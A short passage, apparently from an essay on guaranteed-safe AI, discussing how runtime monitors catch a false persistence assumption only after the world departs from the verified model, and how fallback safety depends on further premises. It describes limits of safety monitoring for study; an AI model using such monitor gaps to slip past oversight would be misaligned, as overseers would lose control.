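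However, part of the objection still stands. A monitor detects a false persistence claim only after the world has departed from the model, so the system is safe only if the fallback works from whatever state it is in by then. The original proof doesn't cover this, because it concerns only steps that the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer can prove that their fallback actions are safe if the deviation is bounded, but the bound is another premise about the world. One researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI has suggested that if the approach is one imperfect layer of protection among several, "guaranteed" is a misnomer.
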